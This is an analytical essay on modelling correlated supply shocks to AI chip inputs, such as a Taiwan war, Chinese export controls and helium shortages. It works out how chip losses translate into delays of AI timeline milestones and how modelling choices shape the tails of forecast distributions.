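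Nexperia makes simple, cheap parts such as diodes and transistors. Carmakers ran short of them within weeks, and Honda stopped a plant in Mexico. AI servers also use such parts in their power supplies, but there is no known loss of AI chips or servers.

On October 9 China announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets and lasers of chipmaking machines. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export some goods that contained even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. China planned to review any use of them in making advanced logic or memory chips case by case. The same day, it also announced controls on lithium batteries, which data centres use for backup power, and on diamond wire, which wafer makers use to slice silicon.

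After Presidents Trump and Xi met on October 30, China suspended the October 9 controls for a year, before most had taken effect, and the United States suspended its ownership rule. The dispute is therefore good evidence that one cause can threaten several inputs, but it shows almost nothing about how much such a threat would reduce output.

Relief can also be correlated, as when one meeting removed the threats to rare earths, batteries and wafer tools together. Because the suspension had a fixed length, a model should raise the hazard rate around the expiry date instead of spreading the risk evenly over the years.

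### A war over Taiwan

A portfolio model that lists logic and packaging as separate inputs has to link them, because a war over Taiwan would stop both. Suppose the war has a 3% chance each year, near the low end of published invasion forecasts. If the model draws the loss of logic and the loss of packaging independently, each at 3%, AI chip supply will be disrupted in 5.9% of simulated years instead of 3%.

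TSMC's factories abroad only partly weaken that link, because its Arizona chips still need packaging in Taiwan. In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) doubted that the United States could become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. In July 2026 TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, including packaging plants, but it is also building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan.

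Supplies of memory and materials would fall too. Micron makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan, and Taiwanese companies are major suppliers of blank wafers and packaging substrates. CSIS estimated in 2024 that roughly 30% of both Japan's and South Korea's imports pass through the Taiwan Strait. Most ships could sail east of the island instead, but a war might also close those waters or make insurers unwilling to cover the voyage.

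Under the minimum rule, these extra losses would hardly change chip output in the first year. If AI chip designers had already lost 90% of their packaging, losing a fifth of their memory wouldn't reduce their output further. The extra losses would matter during the recovery, when Samsung's fabs in South Korea would be the obvious replacement for TSMC's. Those fabs need photoresists from Japan and fuel from overseas, so a war that disrupted Korean and Japanese shipping would delay Samsung's replacement production as well as TSMC's recovery.

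A blockade of Taiwan would also be harder to work around than the closure of Hormuz. When Gulf gas stopped, Taiwan's government obtained assurances of supply from another large LNG producer. A complete blockade would stop tankers from every country, and Taiwan stores only about eleven days' worth of gas.

The trade dispute and the risk of war are connected. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American chip controls have given China less reason to leave Taiwan's fabs undisturbed, and that China has already responded to American restrictions with its own controls on rare earths. Political motives would still matter most, but the risk of war may be higher in years with new export controls.

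### Three ways to model dependence

The simplest way to link shocks is to give the model some events that hit several inputs at once. Marshall and Olkin (1967), in *A Multivariate Exponential Distribution*, worked out the mathematics. Each input can fail through an event of its own, or through one that hits both. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the times until the two inputs first fail, then

$$P(T_1>t_1,\,T_2>t_2)=\exp\big(-\lambda_1t_1-\lambda_2t_2-\lambda_{12}\max(t_1,t_2)\big),$$

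where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the hazard rates of the separate events and $\lambda_{12}$ is that of the common one.

Suppose memory and packaging each have a 10% chance of a shock in any year, and about half of that risk comes from a common event that has a 5% annual chance and disrupts both. Each input then has a 5.3% chance of a separate shock. Both suffer a shock in 5.3% of years, compared with 1% if the shocks were independent.

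The assumptions in common-shock models are easy to challenge because each common event has a name and a probability. The models' weakness is that even five inputs can fail together in 26 groups of two or more. In practice, a forecaster would pick a few events, such as a Taiwan war, a US–China trade dispute and a war in the Gulf, and decide which inputs each would disrupt.

Another approach makes every hazard rate depend on a shared risk factor, such as the level of tension between the United States and China, so that each input is more likely to suffer a shock in a tense year. Suppose one year in five is tense, and each of two inputs has a 30% chance of a shock in a tense year and a 5% chance in a calm one, which averages 10%. Both inputs then suffer a shock in 2% of years. That is twice the figure for independent shocks but well below the figure for the common event, because even in a tense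 year the shocks remain separate accidents or decisions.

Copulas are a more general tool. They describe how variables move together, separately from how each behaves alone, so a forecaster can choose the distribution of losses for each input and then join them. In the best-known version, the Gaussian copula, the computer draws two correlated numbers from a bell curve, one for each input, and an input has a shock if its number falls in the lowest 10%.

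The Gaussian copula understates how often extreme events coincide. With a correlation of 0.5, when one input has a 1-in-10-year shock, the other has one as severe 32% of the time. The figure falls to 13% for 1-in-100-year shocks and 5% for 1-in-1,000-year shocks. For any correlation below one, it approaches zero as the shocks become rarer, because an extreme result requires an unusually bad draw in the part of each input's risk that the inputs don't share, and two such draws seldom coincide.

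Wars behave differently because the most severe losses of memory, packaging and logic are the ones most likely to share a cause. If common events account for half of each input's risk at every level of severity, then when one input fails, the chance that a second fails with it stays near one half, however rare the shock is. The Student t copula is a compromise. With a correlation of 0.5 and four degrees of freedom, which makes joint extremes fairly common, this chance levels off at about 25% as shocks get rarer.

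Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and rating agencies relied heavily on Gaussian copulas to value securities backed by many loans, and the method made mass defaults look too rare. A forecaster of chip supply would repeat the mistake by measuring the correlation between small, frequent disruptions and applying it to wars.

A few named common events plus a shared tension factor seem the best way to represent shared causes of supply loss in AI timeline models. A copula is useful when the size of each loss varies continuously, but few forecasters could defend a particular correlation between, for example, losses of Korean memory and Japanese photoresist.

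### Why linked shocks to different inputs cost less

Suppose memory and packaging each have a 10% chance every year of losing 30% of their supply, and neither has any slack. Chip output falls by 30% if either input is hit, and still by 30% if both are. The chance of a disruption is the sum of the two separate chances minus the chance $q$ that both happen, so the expected loss is

$$0.30\times(0.10+0.10-q).$$

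If the shocks are independent, $q$ is 1%, output falls in 19% of years, and the expected loss is 5.7%. If they always coincide, $q$ is 10%, output falls in 10% of years, and the expected loss is 3%. The other models of dependence give results in between.

| How the shocks are linked | Both inputs hit | At least one hit | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 19% | 5.7% |
| Shared tension factor | 2% | 18% | 5.4% |
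| Gaussian copula, correlation 0.5 | 3.2% | 16.8% | 5.0% |
| Common event causes about half the risk | 5.3% | 14.7% | 4.4% |
| Always together | 10% | 10% | 3.0% |

The correlation also makes yearly output steadier, lowering the standard deviation of the yearly loss from 11.8% with independent shocks to 9% with fully linked ones. In most fields that deal with risk, such as investment or insurance, correlation makes bad years worse because losses add up. If losses added up here, linking the shocks would leave the expected loss at 6% but raise the chance of a 60% loss from 1% to 10%.

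The effect grows with the number of inputs. Five inputs with the same risks cause a disruption in 41% of years if they are independent, but in only 10% if they always fail together. A portfolio of many inputs that leaves out their common causes can therefore greatly exaggerate the expected loss.

This comparison keeps each input's own risk at 10% a year, but adding a common cause that the forecast had left out would raise that risk. The accident rates since 2019, for example, include no war over Taiwan. If a forecaster adds a 5% chance of a common event to two independent 10% risks, the chance of a disruption rises from 19% to 23%, and the expected loss rises from 5.7% to 6.9%, assuming a 30% loss in every case. Forecasters who find that shocks share causes should therefore check whether their rates already include those causes.

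### Why linked suppliers of one input cost more

Shared causes make a total loss more likely when companies can replace each other. Suppose two equal suppliers make all the world's HBM, and each has a 10% chance of stopping in any year. If the risks are independent, both stop in 1% of years. If a shared cause always stops them together, as a war in Korea might stop Samsung and SK Hynix, both stop in 10% of years.

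How much shared causes raise the expected loss depends on spare capacity. If neither supplier can increase its output, the average loss of HBM is 10% whether the shocks are independent or linked. Independent shocks remove half the supply in 18% of years and all of it in 1%, while linked shocks remove all of it in 10%. If the surviving supplier can make up half of what the other has lost, the average loss falls to 5.5% with independent shocks but stays at 10% with linked ones. All the HBM makers are now sold out, so correlation between them mainly changes how the losses are distributed. It would affect the average more if they had spare capacity.

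Reliability engineers have studied the same problem for machines. A series system works only if every part works, like a chip that needs logic, memory and packaging. A parallel system works if at least one part does, like an input with several suppliers. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1967) proves a general result for parts whose conditions are "associated", a strong form of positive dependence. This means that any two measures that never get worse when a part improves have a correlation of zero or more.

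If $r_i$ is the chance that part $i$ works, then for associated parts

$$P(\text{series system works})\ge\prod_i r_i,$$

$$P(\text{parallel system works})\le 1-\prod_i(1-r_i).$$

An engineer who assumed independence would calculate the right-hand sides. That assumption understates the reliability of a series system and overstates that of a parallel system. If two parts each work 90% of the time, a series system works between 81% and 90% of the time, and a parallel system between 90% and 99%.

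Common-shock models satisfy the condition, and so do shared-factor models in which geopolitical tension raises every risk. The condition may not hold for shocks that reduce one buyer's supply but increase another's. For example, when US controls kept Chinese companies from buying HBM after 2024, more of it became available to American designers.

The AI chip supply chain depends on a series of inputs, each with its own group of suppliers, so both effects apply. The next table shows a chain with two inputs and two suppliers for each. Every supplier has a 10% chance of stopping in a year, either supplier can meet all the demand for its input, and chip output stops if both suppliers of either input stop.

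| Which suppliers fail together | Each input fails | Chip output stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% |
| Both suppliers of the same input | 10% | 19% |
| One supplier of each input | 1% | 1% |
| All four | 10% | 10% |

The most dangerous arrangement concentrates each input in a different place, so that trouble in any one of them stops production. Today's industry is close to that, with most leading-edge logic and packaging in Taiwan and most HBM in South Korea. The safest arrangement has two regions that can each make a complete chip. Moving only packaging out of Taiwan would help much less, because AI chips would still need logic from Taiwan, and trouble in the new packaging location could also stop production.

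### What can reverse the result for different inputs

Linked shocks to different inputs cause a smaller total loss than unlinked ones only if a second shortage adds little to the loss from the first. In a real crisis, that condition can fail in several ways.

A common cause can remove the substitutes along with the original supply. After Qatar's helium supply stopped, Russia restricted its own exports in April to protect domestic users (St. John, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, 2026). China banned helium exports in July, although an economist cited by ABC News expected little global effect because China exports so little (*China blocks exports of helium, key for chipmaking*, 2026). QatarEnergy considered gas pipelines that would avoid the Strait of Hormuz but rejected them because, its chief executive said, pipelines and pumping stations can be targets too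 (MarineLink, *QatarEnergy Purchases Long-Term LNG Supplies In Case of Future Hormuz Disruptions*, 2026).

Correlation can increase the expected loss if designers can work around a shortage of only memory or only packaging. Suppose they lose 10% of output when one is hit and the full 30% when both are. Independent shocks then give an expected loss of 2.1%, while linked shocks still give 3%. Whatever the probability of a shock, the two expected losses are equal if workarounds save exactly half of the 30%, and correlation makes the expected loss worse if they save more.

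The previous section's evidence from natural disasters suggests that workarounds prevent little of the loss in the first few months of a shortage and more of it later. A common cause therefore probably reduces the expected loss in a short disruption, but may increase it in one that lasts for years.

Switching suppliers to escape one disruption can also expose chipmakers to a new shared risk. Wang (2026), in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*, warns of this in chipmakers' response to the Hormuz closure. A hurricane or an American export restriction could now threaten the helium supply of Taiwanese and Korean fabs at the same time.

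Shared repair resources can also reverse the result. Damaged factories may need the same engineers, ASML lithography machines and construction crews. If one crew has to repair memory and packaging plants in turn, and chip production needs both, a double shock lasts twice as long as a single one. In the example with 10% risks and 30% losses, linked and independent shocks then cause the same expected loss, 6% of a year's output. If a war also damages ports or power stations, so that two repairs take more than twice as long as one, linked shocks cause a larger expected loss.

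Repairs after attacks can take years. TrendForce reports that strikes on Qatar damaged 17% of its LNG export capacity and that QatarEnergy expected a full recovery to take three to five years. Fabs have needed only days or weeks to recover from recent earthquakes.

The last exception is a conflict that lasts for years. If independent accidents each cut output for one year and a shared conflict cuts it for two, the expected loss from the conflict in the same example is about 6%, slightly more than the 5.7% from the accidents. The difference grows if companies use up their stockpiles in the first year and cannot refill them before the second.

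Persistent tension also makes shocks cluster. In the shared-factor example, suppose a tense year has an 80% chance of being followed by another, so that tense periods last five years on average. The chance that at least one of the two inputs has a shock is 51% in a tense year and 97% over five tense years. A model that used the long-run average of 18% a year would put the five-year chance at 63%.

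The current level of tension therefore matters more than the long-run average for a milestone that might arrive next year. In this example, the chance that at least one of the two inputs has a shock next year is 43% if this year is tense and 12% if it is calm.

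## How does a loss of chips become a delay in AI milestones?

A chip shock delays AI by less than you might expect from the lost output, because the chips already in data centres keep working. Losing 30% of one year's new AI chips would leave the world's computing power about two and a half months behind schedule. The delay to a milestone can be shorter or longer than that, depending mostly on whether chip output returns to the planned level and how much of AI's progress comes from better software rather than more chips.

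### How far the stock falls behind

A supply shock reduces the flow of new chips, not the stock already installed. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Suppose it keeps tripling each year, and a year starts with a stock of 1 unit. In a normal year, the world adds 2 units and ends with 3. If a shock removes 30% of the new chips, the world adds 1.4 units and ends with 2.4.

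The delay is the time the stock would need, at its usual pace, to grow from 2.4 to 3. If the stock normally grows by a factor $g$ each year, the delay in years is

$$d=\frac{\ln(S_{\text{trend}}/S_{\text{actual}})}{\ln g}.$$

The delay here is $\ln(3/2.4)/\ln 3\approx0.20$ years, or 2.4 months. If the world loses all of the year's new chips, the stock stays at 1 and the delay is 12 months. If it loses a share $L$ of them, the stock at the end of the year is $g-(g-1)L$.

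The delay grows faster than the share of output lost. Losing a third of one year's chip output delays milestones by 2.7 months, so three such years in a row delay them by about 8 months. One year with no new chips followed by two normal years delays them by 12 months, although the total percentage lost is the same.

These delays are much shorter than the delays to production. If output doubles every year, a 90% loss sets production back by more than three years. But if that loss lasts only one year, the stock of chips falls ten months behind.

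Growth has slowed a little since 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. It found some signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. The table compares the two growth factors.

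| Share of one year's new chips lost | Delay if the stock triples yearly | Delay if it grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.3 months | 0.3 months |
| 10% | 0.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 30% | 2.4 months | 2.6 months |
| 50% | 4.4 months | 4.7 months |
| 90% | 10.0 months | 10.2 months |
| 100% | 12 months | 12 months |

The growth factor barely changes the delay. Dean expected the stock to grow only 2.25-fold a year, in which case a 30% loss would cause a delay of 2.7 months. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown an average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which gives a delay of 2.4 months.

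A severe earthquake or a fire that shuts a packaging plant for two months might cause a loss of about 4%, which delays the chip stock by around ten days. A single accident of the kind seen since 2019 would therefore be hard to notice in a timeline forecast.

### What happens to output afterwards

The formula assumes that after the shock, the stock grows by the same factor as before, but from a lower level. Output therefore stays below plan in later years too. For example, if a stock of 1 was due to grow 2.5-fold in a year, losing 30% of that year's output leaves it at 2.05 instead of 2.5. The next year's output is then 3.1 instead of the planned 3.75, which is 18% below plan even without another shock.

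That would be a strange result of an earthquake or a strike, after which the same factories reopen and the companies resume their expansion plans. If output returns to plan, the lost chips are still missing, but they become a smaller share of a growing total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that the last two years of shipments make up a large majority of all AI computing power. With 2.5-fold annual growth, their share is 84%.

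A war that destroyed fabs could have the opposite effect. If output fell by 90% and then grew from there at its old rate, the stock would fall further behind every year. The next table shows the delay at the end of each year, assuming 2.5-fold growth and a shock in the first year.

| Lost in year 1 | Output from year 2 | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Back to the original plan | 2.6 months | 1.0 | 0.4 |
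| 30% | Just enough for the stock to grow 2.5-fold | 2.6 months | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 30% | Still 30% below plan | 2.6 months | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| 90% | Back to the original plan | 10.2 months | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 90% | Just enough for the stock to grow 2.5-fold | 10.2 months | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 90% | Still 90% below plan | 10.2 months | 18.5 | 24.2 |

In the last row, the delay eventually levels off at about 30 months. Three years after a 90% loss, the delay can range from five weeks to two years, depending only on how output recovers. To improve a single-catastrophe model, forecasters would probably learn more from studying the recovery than from refining the estimate of the first year's loss.

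In all of these cases, chipmakers never exceed their planned production to make up the lost chips. To make up a 30% loss within a year, they would have to exceed the next year's plan by 12%. They have little room to do so, since demand still outstrips supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Even without extra production, returning to the plan would shrink the delay from 2.6 months to one month within a year.

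If output returns to plan after a shock, the timing of the shock also affects how one large shock compares with several small ones. Losing a third of output in each of three years leaves the chip stock 4.9 months behind at the end of the third year. Losing all of one year's output leaves it 1.3 months behind if the loss comes in the first year, 3.6 if it comes in the second and 12 if it comes in the third, an average of 5.6 months. The single large loss is still slightly worse on average, but it does less damage than the three partial losses if it comes in the first or second year.

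A disruption can also delay the stock's growth without reducing output. If ASML's machines stopped arriving and chip output stayed flat for a year instead of growing 2.5-fold, the stock would end that year almost six months behind. More efficient chips would shorten the delay. Dean attributes about 1.35-fold of yearly growth to them, and if that improvement continued while the number of chips produced each year stayed the same, the delay would be about four months.

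### What a leading company can do about it

Most timeline milestones depend on the computing power of one or a few leading companies, which can partly protect themselves from a shortage. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's running AI chips, by Epoch AI's estimate, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. Many of the remaining chips ran advertising and recommendation systems, less advanced AI models or cloud services for other customers.

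After the 30% loss, the world's stock of chips is 18% below trend. A company that would have had 12% of the world's chips could keep all its planned computing power by raising its share to 14.6%. Companies already trade installed chips on this scale. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

A company can also move chips from serving customers to research. OpenAI spent roughly half of its computing budget on research and development in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). If it lost 18% of its chips, it could maintain its research computing by cutting the other half by about 36%. That would reduce the revenue it needs to pay for the next year's chips.

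Leading AI companies can protect themselves from a chip shortage by outbidding others, but this protection will shrink as they grow. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's tripled each year. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's total and this difference in growth rates continued, they would have about 80% within five years. They could then take few chips from others, so a fall in world chip output would reduce their own growth almost one for one. A portfolio model should therefore give a leading company less protection in 2030 than in 2027.

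### When compute drives all progress

Next, a modeller needs to know how much a shortfall in computing power slows AI. The time-horizon model by Whitfill and colleagues gives the strongest link between the two. It starts from two equations:

$$Y=F(AC),\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

$Y$ is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, and $C$ is the computing power used to train a model. $A$ measures how efficiently algorithms use that power, so doubling $A$ helps as much as doubling $C$. The second equation describes how algorithms improve. $E$ is the computing power spent on experiments, $\lambda$ measures how much additional experiments help, and a larger $\beta$ means new ideas get harder to find more quickly.

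In the long run, the second equation makes $A$ grow at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a company's research computing, then

$$\text{growth of }Y=\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\times\text{growth of research computing},$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage gain in task length from 1% more training compute. Task length and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which is only possible in this model if $\gamma$ is constant. That is why the two growth rates are proportional in this model.

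Whitfill and colleagues used two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether $\gamma$ is constant. Models in each family use the same algorithms but differ in size, and so in training compute. Across 30 data points, a single value of $\gamma$ explained 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark. Correcting for how efficiently each model divided its compute between size and training data raised this to 95%.

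They did not consider this decisive. It covers only two families, they inferred many of the task lengths from other benchmarks, and the gains flattened somewhat for the largest models. The test also holds algorithms fixed, so it offers no evidence for the second equation, and the claim that losing experiment chips slows algorithmic progress in full proportion is an assumption.

They forecast one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, assuming that compute growth after 2030 continues at the rate OpenAI projects for 2029–2030. The delay is four years at 50% reliability and seven years at 80%. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed.

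In one check, adding human researchers to the second equation reduced the slowdown from halving compute growth only slightly, from 50% to about 45%. In another, letting the gains from training compute diminish, as results from the largest models suggested they might, lengthened the delay in reaching one-week tasks from two years to seven.

These delays come from a lasting slowdown, so a forecaster should not use them for an earthquake or a short blockade. If a temporary shock leaves research computing 2.6 months behind its original path, this model eventually delays every later milestone by about 2.6 months, regardless of the milestone's difficulty. If computing power returns to its original path, task length does too. Algorithms recover within months because experiments grow so quickly that recent ones make up most of the total.

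The forecast also depends on the model's assumption that AI will not begin to speed up its own development without more chips. That assumption looks weaker now that METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself.

### When software does most of the work

Chip shocks can matter much less in a model like *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, where AI speeds up AI research and most progress usually comes from software.

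Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly twofold to 37-fold. If training compute grows fourfold a year, combined growth is 14-fold. If compute growth halved, training compute would only double each year. But if algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold regardless, combined growth would still be sevenfold, and progress would be about 26% slower instead of 50%.

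In practice, a loss of chips would also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Even if an AI writes the code for an experiment in a minute instead of a day, the experiment may still have to wait for chips. The AI Futures Project's previous model had counted only labour as an input to software progress. Adding chips for experiments moved its forecast for a superhuman coder about a year later. In the newer model, further improvements in automated coding help less and less as the company runs short of computing power for experiments.

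Choosing better experiments can make up for some missing chips. The project calls this skill "research taste", and AI with more of it learns more from each experiment. With Lifland's median settings, improvements in taste alone can't keep research accelerating after full automation. Each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling instead takes less time than the one before, so losing chips at that stage would probably matter little. In some of the others, the acceleration fades and superintelligence doesn't arrive until more computing power is available.

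AI systems that do research take relatively few chips to run. Dean's scenario for a leading company in 2027 assigns 5–10% of its computing power to running them and 35% to their experiments. A company short of chips could therefore keep all its AI researchers running but would have to do fewer or smaller experiments. Lifland expects companies with abundant AI labour to choose research that needs less computing power, but his model leaves out this shift.

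*Agreements Have a Clock* uses an intermediate rule, in which the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute. Under that rule, a company with 18% fewer chips than planned does research 9% more slowly and falls about five weeks behind over a year.

However, software feedback can make a small delay last longer. Suppose a shortage makes the first AI that can do all of a company's coding arrive six weeks late. The next generation depends on that AI's help, so it also arrives about six weeks late, unless the company has more chips by then than it would have had at the same stage without the shock. A model driven by software therefore tends to give smaller delays from lost chips, but those delays may fade more slowly than the gap in the chip stock.

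### Shocks just before a milestone

A shock at a fab takes about five months to reach a data centre, with a range of roughly four to eight. Under the assumptions already described, a wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold. Epoch AI then allows between 1.5 and 6 months for the chip to start running, with a median of about 3 months.

At any time, many AI chips have been sold but are not yet running. By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s. If installation took one quarter, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running, and if it took two, about 12 million. Epoch AI estimates that about 69% of Google's AI chips and 74% of Meta's were in operation. Even if chip sales had stopped completely, data centres would have kept adding computing power for several months.

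The next table gives the delay to the running stock on the date a milestone is due, assuming 2.5-fold growth, a five-month lag and a loss that continues until that date.

| Shock begins | 30% of output lost | All output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months before | none | none |
| 6 months before | 9 days | 1 month |
| 12 months before | 1.7 months | 7 months |

The milestone itself would probably move by less than this in the six-month case. Whitfill and colleagues point out that companies also need time to train a model on new chips and release it, so chips that start running a few weeks before the milestone contribute little to it.

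A fab shock in December 2026 would start to reduce the number of running chips around May 2027. The AI Futures Project's straight-line extrapolations give July 2027 as the earliest date for a superhuman AI researcher, so the shock would have only about two months to affect that milestone. Even the sudden loss of every fab in Taiwan could hardly delay a milestone that close, though it could delay later ones by years.

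Attacks or power cuts that stop data centres immediately reduce the stock of available chips. The war in the Gulf has already shown that data centres can be targets. A timeline model should apply such losses without the five-month lag, and return the chips to the stock only if they survive.

Prices could also rise before any chips are lost. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly rent for AI chips had risen by about 30% so far that year because supply was tight. News of a blockade could push rents up within days, and a smaller AI company might have to cut its experiments immediately while richer rivals continued theirs.

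## How does each choice shape the tails of the timeline distribution?

A single-catastrophe model leaves most simulated arrival dates unchanged and delays a few by years, while a portfolio model delays nearly all of them by a few months. Even when the average delay is the same, the late tails can differ by years. Neither model changes the early tail much, because a milestone that arrives soon leaves little time for a shock to happen first.

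### A five-year comparison

The following numbers are illustrative, chosen to give both models nearly the same average delay. In the single-catastrophe model, there is a 3% chance each year of an event that delays the milestone by 48 months, and the event can happen only once. In the portfolio model, each of five inputs has a 15% chance per year of a shock that delays the milestone by 1.8 months. Over five years, the average delays in months are

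$$48\,(1-0.97^5)\approx 6.78\qquad\text{and}\qquad 5\times5\times0.15\times1.8=6.75.$$

The second sum assumes the portfolio's delays add up. The table also shows the results if only the scarcest input counts in each year, and if a shared cause always hits all five inputs together.

| Model | Mean delay | Median | 95th percentile | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophe | 6.8 months | 0 | 48 | 48 |
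| Portfolio, independent shocks, delays added | 6.75 months | 7.2 | 12.6 | 45 |
| Portfolio, independent shocks, scarcest input only | 5.0 months | 5.4 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Portfolio, all five hit together, scarcest input only | 1.35 months | 1.8 | 3.6 | 9 |
| Portfolio, all five hit together, delays added | 6.75 months | 9.0 | 18.0 | 45 |

The catastrophe happens in 14% of runs. The other 86% have no delay, so the median delay is zero. A graph of the delays would have a tall spike at zero, a small hump at 48 months and nothing in between.

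In the portfolio with added delays, by contrast, only 1.7% of runs have no shocks, and most runs lose between 3.6 and 10.8 months. If all five inputs failed in all five years, the total delay would be 45 months, still less than the delay from the single catastrophe.

Under the minimum rule, the portfolio's average delay falls to 5.0 months, or to 1.35 months if the five inputs always fail together. When delays add up, correlation leaves the average unchanged but raises the 95th percentile from 12.6 to 18 months.

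Percentiles can be misleading for the catastrophe model. Its 85th percentile delay is zero and its 86th is 48 months. With a hazard rate of 1% instead of 3%, the event happens in 4.9% of runs, so the 95th percentile is also zero. A forecaster who reported only that percentile would appear to have left catastrophe out of the model. The probability of a delay longer than a year is a more stable number to report. It is 14% at the 3% hazard rate and 5% at the 1% rate.

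Both sets of assumptions are pessimistic. If the stock of AI chips normally grows 2.5-fold a year, a 48-month delay corresponds to four years without any new chips, and a 1.8-month delay corresponds to losing about 21% of one year's new chips. The latter is roughly ten times the largest loss of any input's yearly output since 2019. If each input had a 15% chance of such a loss each year, about six would be expected since then, but none has happened. If each shock instead caused a ten-day delay, which is closer to what a severe accident might cause, the portfolio's average delay would be 1.2 months and its 95th percentile 2.3 months.

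### Severe common causes restore the late tail

Shared causes look almost harmless in the table's fourth row, but that row assumes that an event hitting five inputs delays AI no more than an event hitting one. This assumption is unlikely to hold for a war, which could also destroy substitutes and occupy the engineers who would repair the damage.

Suppose a common event has a 5% chance each year of hitting all five inputs. Each input also has an independent risk of 10.5%, which keeps its total risk at 15%. Only the scarcest input counts. The next table varies only the delay from a common event.

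| Delay from a common event | Mean delay over five years | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months | 4.1 months | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 6 months | 5.1 months | 5.4 | 11.4 |
| 12 months | 6.6 months | 5.4 | 17.4 |
| 24 months | 9.6 months | 5.4 | 29.4 |

At least one common event happens in 23% of runs. Making the event more severe quickly lengthens the late tail, while the median rises once and then stays at 5.4 months. With a 12-month delay, the portfolio has nearly the same average as the single-catastrophe model but a much shorter tail. With a 24-month delay, the portfolio starts to resemble the single-catastrophe model, with one group of runs below nine months and another above two years.

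A portfolio of shocks can therefore have a long late tail, but correlation alone doesn't create one under the minimum rule. The tail comes from the severity of the common event, so a modeller needs evidence about how much worse a shortage of every input is than a shortage of one.

### Why small shocks rarely add up to a large one

The portfolio with added delays has 25 possible shocks, of which 3.75 happen on average. Larger totals quickly become improbable. Eight shocks are 40% as likely as seven, and fourteen are 15% as likely as thirteen. A delay of more than two years needs at least fourteen shocks, which happens in about one run in 400,000.

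When extreme values are very rare, a system-wide failure happens because everything goes wrong, which Rhee (2019) calls the conspiracy principle in a talk on rare events. When extreme values are common, a few catastrophes cause the failure.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of a large value falls slowly as the value increases. For sums of independent, heavy-tailed variables, mathematicians have a more precise result called the principle of the single big jump. Vezzani, Barkai and Burioni (2018), in *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling*, state it for $N$ variables with the same distribution. When $x$ is large,

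$$P(X_1+\dots+X_N>x)\approx P(\max_i X_i>x)\approx N\,P(X>x).$$

A very large total almost always comes from one very large part, because one extreme value is more likely than several moderately large ones.

To see the effect on a portfolio, replace the fixed 1.8-month delay with a random one that has the same average but follows a power law:

$$P(X>x)=\left(\frac{0.6}{x}\right)^{1.5}\quad\text{for }x\ge0.6\text{ months}.$$

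Half of these shocks cause a delay of less than a month. But over five years there is a 1.5% chance that at least one causes a delay of more than two years, and a 0.5% chance that one causes a delay of more than four. The chance that the total delay exceeds four years is about 0.6%, so in roughly four-fifths of the runs where this happens, a single shock is enough to cause a delay that long.

Beyond about four years, the heavy-tailed portfolio behaves like a single-catastrophe model with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year and a random severity. The rule for combining losses also matters less there, because the minimum rule keeps only the largest loss in each year, and that loss accounts for most of the total.

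Data from ordinary years are weak evidence of whether a tail is heavy. Vezzani and colleagues note that the principle can hold even when the middle of the total's distribution is close to a bell curve. A portfolio could match a decade of small disruptions well and still badly misestimate the probability of a four-year delay.

A year without any new chips delays growth in the chip stock by only 12 months, which puts a physical limit on how heavy the tail can be. A delay of several years requires output to stay low for several years, so the weight of the tail depends mainly on how long recovery takes.

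Limits of this kind don't necessarily stop one shock from dominating. Vezzani and colleagues extend the principle to particles whose fixed speed limits how far they can travel in a given time. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) shows that the principle can also hold for distributions that aren't heavy-tailed. For example, a portfolio of many small shocks and one rare 48-month shock has a strict upper limit, but nearly all its long delays come from the rare shock.

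Shared causes complicate the principle. Foss and Richards (2008), in *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables*, start by splitting the probability that two losses together exceed $x$:

$$P(X_1+X_2>x)=P(X_1>x)+P(X_2>x)-P(\text{both}>x)+P(\text{neither}>x\text{, but the sum is}).$$

For independent losses of the heavy-tailed kind they study, the last two terms become negligible as $x$ grows, which leaves the single big jump. They then consider dependent losses that become independent once a shared factor is known, as in a model where US–China tension raises every hazard rate. The principle still holds if the factor doesn't make large losses too likely, or if the conditions in which it does are rare enough.

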